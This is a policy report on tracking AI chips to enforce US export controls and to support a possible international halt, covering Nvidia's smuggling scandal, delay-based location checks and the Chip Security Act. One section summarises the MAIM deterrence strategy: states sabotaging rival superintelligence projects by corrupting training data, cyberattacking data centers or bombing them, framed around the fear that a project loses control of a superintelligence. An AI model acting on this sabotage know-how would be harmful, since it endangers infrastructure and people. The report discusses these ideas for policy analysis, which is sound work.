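Nvidia knew what it had sold to one of its major customers and sent people to count the servers, but still could not account for more than a third of the chips. That gap does not show where the chips went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

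Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, learned of a federal investigation into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024". Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after it could not complete some inspections of shipments. Yet Huang told Bloomberg that November that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. When senators reminded him of this at a hearing, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, he replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

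The Megaspeed case became a political crisis in October 2026, when the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her but told senators that he did not believe she was a spy. Commerce agents had spent months on the case before it passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On November 23, 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts what American exporters may sell to a company.

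Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). He had privately conceded something similar to House members two days earlier. He said he still had no proof against Megaspeed, though Nvidia was looking into it. In The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he says the smuggling occurs "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". A seller that checks only its own customers would miss smuggling that far down the supply chain.

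Not all the senators who pressed Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, wanted a faster race. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, spoke of American "dominance for generations to come". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, called for limits on AI development at the same hearing, but she also wanted American chips kept from the Chinese military (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

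### Should the United States sell China more chips?

Supporters of American dominance disagree about whether China should be a customer. Huang has long argued that shutting Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market. On his account, Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia chips buy from Huawei, which can use the income and experience to improve its products and eventually set global standards. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against tighter controls. Supporters of trade add that legal sales pay for American research. In their view, the smuggling cases prove that chips get past export controls and give no reason to expect stricter controls to stop them.

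The White House plan similarly recommends selling American technology to allies so that they don't come to depend on China's. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the Trump administration also agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved customers in China in exchange for 25% of the revenue.

By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. That is almost twice the 466,000 chips that Epoch estimates smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. The approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both now on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments, so nobody has been able to test whether these sales would have held Huawei back.

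China's actions weaken the case for selling it AI chips. When the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip, so Huawei may get its protected market whatever Washington decides. Advocates of tighter controls also cite testimony that the controls have slowed China's progress in making AI chips. And if Huawei can fill only a fraction of Chinese demand, each American chip sold there adds computing power that China could not yet have produced itself.

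If the decisive advances in AI come within a few years, as Aschenbrenner expected, Huawei may not have time to turn a protected market into an advantage. But if the race lasts several decades, a strong Chinese chip industry could harm the United States more than early chip sales to China would have.

Legal sales to China would also require more detailed tracking. The check in the AI Action Plan would confirm that a chip is outside China, which is useless for a chip that BIS has allowed in. To learn whether Tencent had passed its chips on to the military, BIS would need to know which company held them and in which building.

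### What Nvidia changed in November 2026

Nvidia began to make concessions before Huang testified. In early November, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the company had told overseas cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. After BIS issued its remote-access rule, sellers of Nvidia chips reportedly went much further and refused to supply cloud providers that rented any capacity to Chinese companies (Leon, *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*).

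On November 30, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking software. It also signaled that it was open to government limits on exports of advanced chips to American adversaries. A Reuters report in The Standard called this a notable shift for a company that had long resisted tighter controls. Nvidia now supports legislation to formally authorize the remote-access restrictions, though in July it warned that a bill to regulate such access could have "a material impact on our business".

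The concession on direct exports cost Nvidia little, because its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centers was already near zero in August. The limits on renting cost it more, because they affect the overseas data centers that Chinese developers had turned to instead.

Nvidia will also inspect equipment at customers' sites after delivery and appoint a chief compliance officer who reports to Huang. But it has not disclosed what happens to a provider that fails to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software covered just over 100,000 data center GPUs at the time of the announcement, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported.

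Nvidia has conceded much less about its own conduct. Huang maintains that the company never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them to China. According to Sözcü's *Çip kaçakçılığından evlilik dışı ilişkiye! Nvidia CEO'su 11 saat sorgulandı*, he also told the Senate that no company can stop smuggling alone and that Nvidia must follow the policy the government sets. Even if he is sincere, that may not settle the legal question, because American export law treats willful avoidance of the facts as knowledge. Investigators will therefore look at which warnings Nvidia received about Megaspeed and what it did about them.

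Huang still makes the argument about Huawei, and he repeated it to House members on December 1. The argument is compatible with tracking, because a company that wants permission to sell more chips abroad has good reason to prove that those it has already sold are still where they should be.

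## Why do opposed plans ask for the same measures?

The MIRI draft and the American plans to stay ahead of China depend on records of where AI chips are, checks that the chips are still there, and export controls. The plans disagree about how governments should use these measures.

The table below uses the MIRI draft as its example of a halt plan. The dominance column combines the AI Action Plan, current export controls and the Chip Security Act, which was still before Congress in April 2026. The bill is meant to slow Chinese AI and give the United States more time to advance its own, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it would first require location verification within 180 days, and would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized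 use.

| Question | Halt plan | Dominance plan |
|---|---|---|
| Whose chips go on record? | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in every member country, including the United States and China | Exported American chips, chiefly those that might reach China |
| Who reads the record? | An international technical body, the United States and China | The exporting company and BIS |
| What triggers action? | An undeclared cluster, a forbidden training run, or chips whose use inspectors cannot verify | Signs that a chip has left its approved location or that someone has tampered with it |
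| What happens then? | Owners must switch chips off; members may turn to sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military attack | The exporter reports to BIS, which can investigate, impose penalties and refuse further licenses |
| When may the system end? | When the United States and China both agree to lift it | Whenever the US government changes its rules |

The two plans differ in every row. Only the halt plan would show the record to Chinese officials. Scher and colleagues would have the technical body pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. Under American export controls, buyers mostly report to Washington. A Fudan University commentary calls a BIS review of purchases above 1,000 chips "a largely one-way transparency requirement", because applicants would have to disclose sensitive business information such as the purpose of their data center.

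The American government can also loosen its own controls quickly. The Commerce Department issued a regulation allowing H200 sales to China about five weeks after President Trump announced the decision, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*. CNAS (2026) described the regulation as a statement of current policy, which the administration can change at any time.

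Suppose a company in Texas uses 100,000 H100s to train a new model. The run would pass the legal limit under the MIRI draft in about three hours. A supporter of American dominance would see the same run as a success, and no export rule requires anyone to record the chips. Now suppose a dealer in Singapore ships 100 H100s to Shenzhen. American officials would treat this as smuggling unless BIS had granted a license. China would be a member under the MIRI draft, so the technical body would normally approve the sale if the chips were going to a declared facility.

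### Chip tracking and the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call for tracking AI chips but reject both a voluntary moratorium and an American bid to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

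They argue that a moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities it would prohibit, and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. An American crash program would fail because China would not wait to see whether the United States lost control of a superintelligence, endangering China along with everyone else, or kept control and could dictate terms to China.

They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any such project, and they call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A threatened government would start by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or the model, then openly attack the data center's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, and at the extreme bomb the building. If every government expects this response, none has much reason to try for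 a monopoly. The paper says it describes this situation and does not advocate attacks, but it also recommends that states improve their ability to carry out these cyberattacks.

The MIRI draft also permits sabotage, but the treaty defines what is forbidden and the Executive Council reviews each attack. Under MAIM, each government decides for itself how much progress by a rival is too much, so two governments could easily set different limits. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want rivals to make their responses clear in advance. They also suggest inspections, so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs consumer services.

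Threats of sabotage are less likely to restrain terrorists, so the strategy uses chip tracking to keep computing power away from them and from small hostile states. It compares AI chips to enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for licenses that identify the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with good records could earn exemptions if they reported every resale or move. Officers would visit data centers, and tamper-evident cameras would watch the chips between visits. The disposal of chips declared broken or obsolete would be verified. The United States would encourage China to guard its own chips, much as it helped Russia secure nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

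The paper proposes measuring progress by the number of high-end AI chips whose location is unknown. Both BIS and a halt coalition could use that number. The paper's example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that sends its chips to China, so a system intended to stop terrorists would in practice also enforce the American controls on China.

Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to end eventually. They hope economic growth will ease tensions between the great powers, which could then develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision. Until then, AI development continues, and states compete to make more chips and drones. The strategy therefore treats a reckless race as a danger, as the halt plan does, while keeping much of the dominance plan's emphasis on national strength.

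### Both sides need to know who has computing power

The opposed plans ask for the same measures partly because both require knowing who holds AI chips. A halt coalition needs this information to find clusters to inspect, and BIS needs it to identify smugglers to penalize. But the coalition has to know about American companies as well as foreign ones, while BIS mainly needs to know who holds chips abroad. The notices that CNAS proposed would begin only when a chip leaves the United States.

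Records matter most for the smaller groups of chips that intelligence agencies may miss. A smuggler's shipment and a secret training cluster are both likely to start with such a group, so the two sides' needs overlap more here than for the giant American data centers.

### Chips are easier to count than ideas

The properties of computing power described earlier, such as the small number of producers, are the same whatever a government wants to do with the information. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the computing power used to train a model correlates more than 95% with its scores on standard tests. Anyone who wants to speed up AI, slow it down or keep it from someone else therefore has a reason to start with chips.

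If this explanation is right, the plans should disagree about inputs that nobody can count, such as research on better training methods, and they do. The MIRI draft would restrict this research. Aschenbrenner wanted American laboratories to continue it and guard the results from Chinese spies. Hendrycks and colleagues would protect the research from terrorists but not from the most capable governments, because security that strict would drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies.

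The plans' different goals explain some of this disagreement, but those goals differ just as much on chips, where the plans still choose the same tools. Of the four explanations, this one best accounts for why the plans target chips rather than something else. It doesn't explain why people who want a halt would support an American system designed to help the United States win.

### Tracking now and deciding later

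One reason is that the same chip registry could serve both goals. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024), a report from the research group Convergence Analysis, described a US law that would direct BIS to register high-end AI chips when they are made and to require a report whenever one changes hands. The registry would not limit anyone's computing power, but it would make later limits easier to introduce, including a cap on how much computing power an organization may have. It would also probably make Chinese AI developers less competitive, because BIS could enforce its export controls better.

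Convergence Analysis claimed that one registry would bring both benefits. The effect on China would come first, since export controls already exist. The limits would require another political decision, which might never be made.

Registering new chips would be easy, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market and the government would need to deal with only two or three companies. Tracking each chip after that would be much harder. The United States had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between themselves. It could threaten to cut them off from American supply chains, but Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to the surveillance. BIS would also need more money from Congress.

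Scher and colleagues warn that waiting would also make chips harder to trace, because they would spread further. They estimate that once engineers have developed secure monitoring devices, waiting for new chips with the devices built in might take four years. Refitting existing chips could take one or two, but only if somebody is already tracking them. For supporters of a halt, this is a good argument for starting to track chips early, even if an agreement looks unlikely.

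Supporters of dominance, by contrast, want to sell more chips without losing track of them. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, part of a set of proposals for American industrial policy called the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, recommends easing the export rules for chips with built-in security features, so that foreign buyers don't turn to other suppliers. A tracking system introduced for this reason could increase the number of chips in use around the world, and a halt coalition would later have to monitor them all.

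U.S. policy so far suits the dominance plan better. The AI Action Plan included location checks but no chip registry. To cap an organization's computing power, a regulator would also need a registry listing all the chips the organization owns. Convergence Analysis had expected a registry to come before any requirement for on-chip security features, which it considered difficult to build and probably easy to bypass.

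### Safety groups and the language of competition

The Center for AI Safety is best known for a one-sentence statement from 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Its campaign arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, supports the Chip Security Act, but the fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* never mentions extinction or loss of control over AI. Instead, it says that the United States leads because it controls 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China only 15%, and that location checks would keep American AI "dominant globally".

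The campaign argues mainly that location checks would let American companies export more chips. Without them, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which send customers to Chinese suppliers, and generous approvals, which let smugglers obtain more chips. Some of the campaign's evidence supports the bill less well. It cites a US company that paid $140 million after its software helped the Chinese military simulate hypersonic missiles, but a location check on AI chips would not have caught that.

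Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, aimed to end "the race to godlike AI". Few members of Congress would vote for a bill on those grounds, but many already worry about China. Although Convergence Analysis exists to reduce future risks from AI, in 2024 it expected the government to take an interest in chip registration because of competition with China.

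This does not show that the campaign is insincere. Hendrycks, who directs the center, also argued openly for American competitiveness in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A person can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and also prefer that China have fewer chips in the meantime. Safety groups support this particular bill because they are looking for allies, but that can't explain why the White House wanted location checks, since the AI Action Plan does not present them as preparation for a halt.

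The need for allies also affects what the bill contains. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund assures readers that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are, and that the checks would not enable government surveillance. It also notes that the bill does not require a particular technology and would accept periodic audits. These promises make the bill easier to pass, but they would leave a future halt coalition with less information, because its inspectors would need direct access to the chips and to what they are computing.

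### Is the agreement only verbal?

A skeptic could reply that the two sides share little more than vocabulary. One side uses "tracking" to mean an international inventory that covers American companies, and the other uses it to mean export checks intended to keep chips from China. On this view, building one system would bring a government little closer to having the other.

The table supports the objection on purpose and control. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", which a dominance plan is supposed to protect. Better wording would not remove that conflict. A government also could not turn one system into the other just by changing its purpose, because different people would read the records and the law would authorize different responses.

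But the table compares how governments would use the information, and much of the information is the same. BIS's existing sales reports and the MIRI register both cover the type, number, and location or destination of the chips. Most of the data for both would come from the same few companies.

Scher and colleagues also list national measures that governments could take today to prepare for their agreement, including starting to track AI chips, funding research on location verification, and setting up a group within the US government to plan its introduction. The United States could do all of this for its own reasons and without asking China. A halt coalition could then use the American records of exported chips, but it would still have to register the chips inside the United States and find out how their owners were using them.

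## How can a chip's location be checked after it is sold?

An export record shows BIS where a chip was supposed to go. Checking whether it is still there a year later requires visiting the data center, relying on the owner's report, or querying the chip itself. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines six ways to check location that could be in use within about a year. It rates three as highly effective: visiting the site, demanding that the owner send back particular chips at short notice, and timing how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

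### Timing a chip's reply

The timing method is called delay-based verification and has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place (a "landmark") sends the chip a challenge, usually a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an earlier reply won't work.
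4. The server converts the time that has passed into a maximum distance.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal had 2.5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is at most 500 km away:

maximum distance = (5 ms ÷ 2) × 200 km per ms = 500 km

Each extra millisecond of delay, whatever its cause, adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance. Cables rarely run straight, routers slow traffic, and the chip needs time to compute its signature, so the chip is usually closer than that maximum.

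A fast reply is much more informative than a slow one. Suppose a landmark in Singapore challenges a chip that BIS licensed for Johor, just across the strait. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there over fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply after 5 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen, while one after 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a slow connection in Johor. The 5-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within about 500 km of Singapore, an area that includes Kuala Lumpur as well as Johor.

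Using several landmarks can narrow the area, because each reply puts the chip inside a circle around one server and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that turning delays into distances is a technical problem, and Scher and Thiergart describe the method's precision as relatively low. Precision improves when the landmark is close, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure processors that would enforce rules on AI chips. If a landmark got a reply within 0.1 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 10 km of it.

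BIS mainly wants to know that a chip is not in China, so an error of a few hundred kilometers often doesn't matter. A halt coalition would need to know which building the chip is in, so it would have to put landmarks at or near every declared facility, or send inspectors as well.

The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Engineers have made a basic version work on H100s.

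### Keys, servers and silent chips

A location check is only as reliable as the protection of the chip's secret key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that stronger physical protection would make location checks much more trustworthy than they are on existing chips. The landmark servers need protection too, because anyone who controls one can falsify its measurements.

The 500 km limit also depends on the signal traveling through fiber. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious operator would treat a 5-millisecond reply as proof only that the chip is within 750 km. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could manipulate a network connection to make a chip seem farther away or closer. They recommend more landmarks near places with a high risk of smuggling, and a central registry that lists an address for each chip. Without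 a registry, the server's measurements might show that a chip is near Singapore but not whether it is supposed to be there.

Chips in a crate or a warehouse can't reply, so the method misses diversion between the factory and the data center, the stage that the CSIS proposals for certified distributors and shippers were meant to protect. A chip that stops replying may be broken, in storage, or running in another country without a connection to the landmarks. Authorities would need to decide how long a chip may go without replying before its owner has to explain.

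### Visits, certificates and recalled chips

The table compares the delay check with the main alternatives.

| Method | Cost | Precision | Whom the government must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High: staff, travel and access to the building | Individual chips at one address, on the day of the visit | The inspectors, and the chips' labels unless inspectors test the machines |
| Owner's certificate | Low | As good as the owner's records | The owner |
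| Reporting software | Low | Individual chips, but the location may come from the owner | The software company and the owner who installs it |
| Delay check | Low | Usually a region or country | Whoever runs the landmarks and protects the keys |
| Recall of random chips | Moderate: shipping, secure storage and trained staff | Shows that a chip was within a day or two's shipping | The staff who examine the returned chips |

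Inspectors can read serial numbers, but smugglers can copy them. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers put copied labels on dummy servers to fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that machines run and, ideally, to have a chip prove its identity with its secret key. The key would identify the chip while the inspector confirmed where it was.

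Inspectors also need the customer's cooperation, and Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's inspections, The Korea Times reported. They must also know what they should find, but BIS's records of how many chips a company has received over time don't show how many it still has at each site. BIS already requires some approved foreign data centers to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and it could extend that duty to others. More visits would require more money. The Trump administration asked for $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think the agency would still be short of money.

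Inspectors can check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If an owner has secretly sold a tenth of its chips, a sample of 30 would include at least one missing chip about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 1% are missing, inspectors would need to sample about 300 for a similar chance.

The same arithmetic applies to recalls, in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A smuggler would struggle to get a chip back from China in time. Data centers replace some chips anyway. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, staff replaced about 0.45% a year. But BIS would need a registry to choose which chips to recall, and embassy staff would have to learn to spot fakes.

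Video inspections cost less than in-person visits, but an owner could use AI to fake live video of a data center. The auditor should therefore give staff unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack.

Certificates cost even less. They make most sense when an established American cloud company runs its own data center abroad and would lose a lot by lying. A certificate from a company that BIS suspects of being a front is worth very little.

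Avellar and Grunewald would run delay checks continuously, confirm the results with occasional video inspections, and send inspectors to high-risk buyers or sites where something looked wrong. They also draw a lesson from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which once relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities. That reliance contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program, and the agency now considers much broader information about each country. Similarly, location checks can confirm where a registered chip is but cannot find one that nobody registered. This is a bigger problem for a halt coalition than for BIS, since a hidden cluster could defeat the whole agreement.

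### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is the free tracking software that covered more than 100,000 data center chips by the end of November 2026. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. According to Nvidia, customers install a small program on their servers. The program collects data on the chips' power use, temperature, activity, errors and software versions, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. It can't change the servers' settings, and Nvidia has published its code so that customers can see what it collects.

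On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the software can also check daily that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The chip signs a description of its state, and an Nvidia service compares the description with the expected values. The software monitors older Hopper chips, such as the H100, but doesn't offer this check for them.

It is less clear how the software establishes location. According to TechInformed, Reuters reported that it would estimate a chip's location by timing communication with Nvidia's servers, starting with Blackwell chips. Wccftech described the result as the country in which the chip is operating. But Nvidia does not mention timing in its May 2026 technical description. It says that customers can view their chips by groups of machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. If the customer supplies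 that location, BIS would still be relying on the owner to certify where the chips are, though in a more convenient form.

The requirement Nvidia announced on November 30 applies to "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia as saying the tool lets them "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that Nvidia did not announce a starting date or explain how it would check locations during audits.

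A smuggler won't install tracking software on chips in Shenzhen, so requiring the software would be useful mainly if Nvidia compared the number of chips it had sold to a neocloud with the number reporting their location. A company that bought 10,000 chips and had only 6,000 reporting would have to account for the other 4,000. Sales through resellers make this harder, since Nvidia may not know who ended up with the chips.

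Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a regional hub in Malaysia, said his company would use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software if it helped customers get approval for chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He also worried that the new American rules would slow sales to honest customers in the region.

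### The Chip Security Act

So far Nvidia decides who must use its software, and it could change that policy. The Chip Security Act would legally require checks on exported AI chips. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Huizenga offered a revised text that June in his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

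The bill became weaker along the way.

| | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What the check must do | Verify the chip's location | Show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip | The same, as far as this fits Commerce's own recommendations |
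| Reports of diversion or tampering | Mandatory | Mandatory | Commerce may require them |
| Stronger checks later | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

The June text accepts four kinds of check:

- regular on-site audits or inventories
- regular certificates from an American company, its subsidiary or another owner that Commerce considers reliable; American companies must also show that they have continuous control of the chips
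- delay checks using a trusted landmark
- any other method that gives Commerce "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

Commerce could vary the checks by region or company. If it accepted mostly audits and certificates, exporters could comply without any chip reporting its position. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare, so she wants random visits or very short notice. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but her point about surprise is sound, and Commerce could fix the problem when it writes the rules.

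Under the June text, Commerce would have 210 days to recommend checks to Congress, 270 days to propose rules and a year to make them final. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the first requirement could come as late as December 2027. Commerce would then have until the end of 2028 to first assess stronger checks and two more years, until the end of 2030, to require them. Commerce could act sooner.

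The part most useful to a future halt, in effect a registry of exported AI chips, is optional. Commerce "may" record the location and current user of every exported chip, and may require designers, manufacturers, sellers and others to supply the information. Rehman wants the registry to be mandatory, partly because its records could later help verify a treaty. Avellar and Grunewald similarly see export enforcement as a chance to test methods that an international agreement might need.

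Another change moved the bill further from what a halt would need. A marked-up July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) shows that the original wording would have required Commerce to study ways to verify chips' workloads and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. Neither is in the June 2026 text, which would still let Commerce study other ways to prevent unauthorized use if it chose to.

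Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to show that its other powers had not solved the problem of competing foreign chips, and give Congress 30 days' notice with detailed figures.

On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott became the last congressional leader to approve adding the bill to the annual defense package, the reporter Maggie Eastland wrote, citing unnamed people familiar with the negotiations. They said the negotiations had changed the bill very little. The final text was not yet public, and Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence, three days before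 Scott's approval, made that position harder to defend.

### Would tracking make chips less secure?

Nvidia has also objected on security grounds. In August 2025, it responded to proposals for switches that could turn off exported chips remotely by saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A hidden way in for the American government could also let in hackers. Foreign customers also have reason to worry, because a government that can shut down a smuggler's chips could shut down those in a bank or hospital during a trade dispute.

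A delay check requires much less than a kill switch. The chip only has to sign a message, which recent AI chips can already do, and nobody needs the power to stop the chip or read its data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes an even more private version, in which the chip measures its own distance from the landmark and reveals only that it is in an allowed area. Huizenga's amendment states that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, physical hardware changes, "geofencing" (which would stop a chip from working outside a set area), or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

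These answers deal well with the timing check but less well with the system around it. Any program that communicates with outside servers gives attackers a new target. A central list of where the world's AI chips are would be valuable to spies and to anyone planning the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect. Huizenga's amendment directs Commerce to prioritize reducing such risks when it develops stronger checks, but the amendment cannot remove them.

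Customers may also doubt that the checks will stay limited. Fleet Intelligence began as an optional tool, and about a year later Nvidia made it compulsory for a group of customers. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, but a later administration could try to require them under the department's other export powers, which the amendment leaves intact. Chinese buyers would have more reason than most to fear this. If a halt coalition adopted the strongest options in the MIRI draft, such as switches for disabling another country's clusters, it could not promise its members that their chips had no remote shutdown.

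## What can cloud customer checks reveal about a training run?

A location check can confirm that a chip is still in Johor even if a company in Shanghai is using it over a network. A cloud provider that checks its customers can learn who they are, how many chips they rent and for how long. From this it can work out the largest model they could have trained on those chips, but usually not whether they trained a model at all.

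Advice dating from January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, kept such rentals outside American export controls, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on sales to China, according to a National Law Review (2026) article on the new rule. Smugglers probably sent some of those chips on to China. But a Chinese company had less need of smugglers if it could rent the same chips in Malaysia, which BIS then treated as legal.

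### The original case for customer checks

In October 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed a way to close the rental gap and to warn the US government when somebody was developing an unusually capable model. Providers would verify customers who used more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, and report high-risk customers. The government would adjust the amount over time so that the scheme covered frontier developers but not smaller users. Egan and Heim saw a clear advantage over controls on chip sales, because a cloud provider can suspend a customer at any time, while a seller can't take back an exported chip.

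President Biden's executive order on AI, signed the same month, adopted part of this idea. Developers had to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the capacity of roughly 100,000 H100s, had to report the cluster's location and capacity. The order also directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

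Commerce had proposed the cloud rules in January 2024. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify every foreign customer's identity, including its address, means of payment and IP addresses. A provider that knew a foreign customer was training a large model would have had to tell Commerce how much computation the run would take and when it would start and finish. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal, and it seems to have stalled since. Trump's revocation removed the basis for the training reports, but the identity checks rested on an order he had signed in January 2021, so a later administration could revive them more easily than the training reports.

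The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licenses for remote access to controlled chips and penalize companies that provide it without a license. Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed a Senate version, but the bill had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November.

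BIS had already put customer checks into some individual licenses. Under the conditions published in January for exports of certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026), the Chinese buyer must screen its own users to keep unauthorized parties from reaching the chips remotely. This makes the buyer responsible for running checks on behalf of the US government, which is trying to limit that same buyer's access.

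### What the remote-access rule restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. The bureau issued it, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

Like the existing chip controls, the rule concerns companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center outside the United States if they know that the data center gives these companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. BIS will decide applications case by case.

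A data center has to add up the capacity that all such customers can use. Ten Chinese companies renting 80 H100s each would together exceed the limit, even though none comes close alone.

Because the limit is in TPP, the number of chips falls as the chips improve. The National Law Review article calculated how many of each would exceed it:

| Nvidia hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
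|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a low limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. The Biden administration published this worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced it. In May 2025, BIS was still telling exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, while 758 H100s draw about one megawatt.

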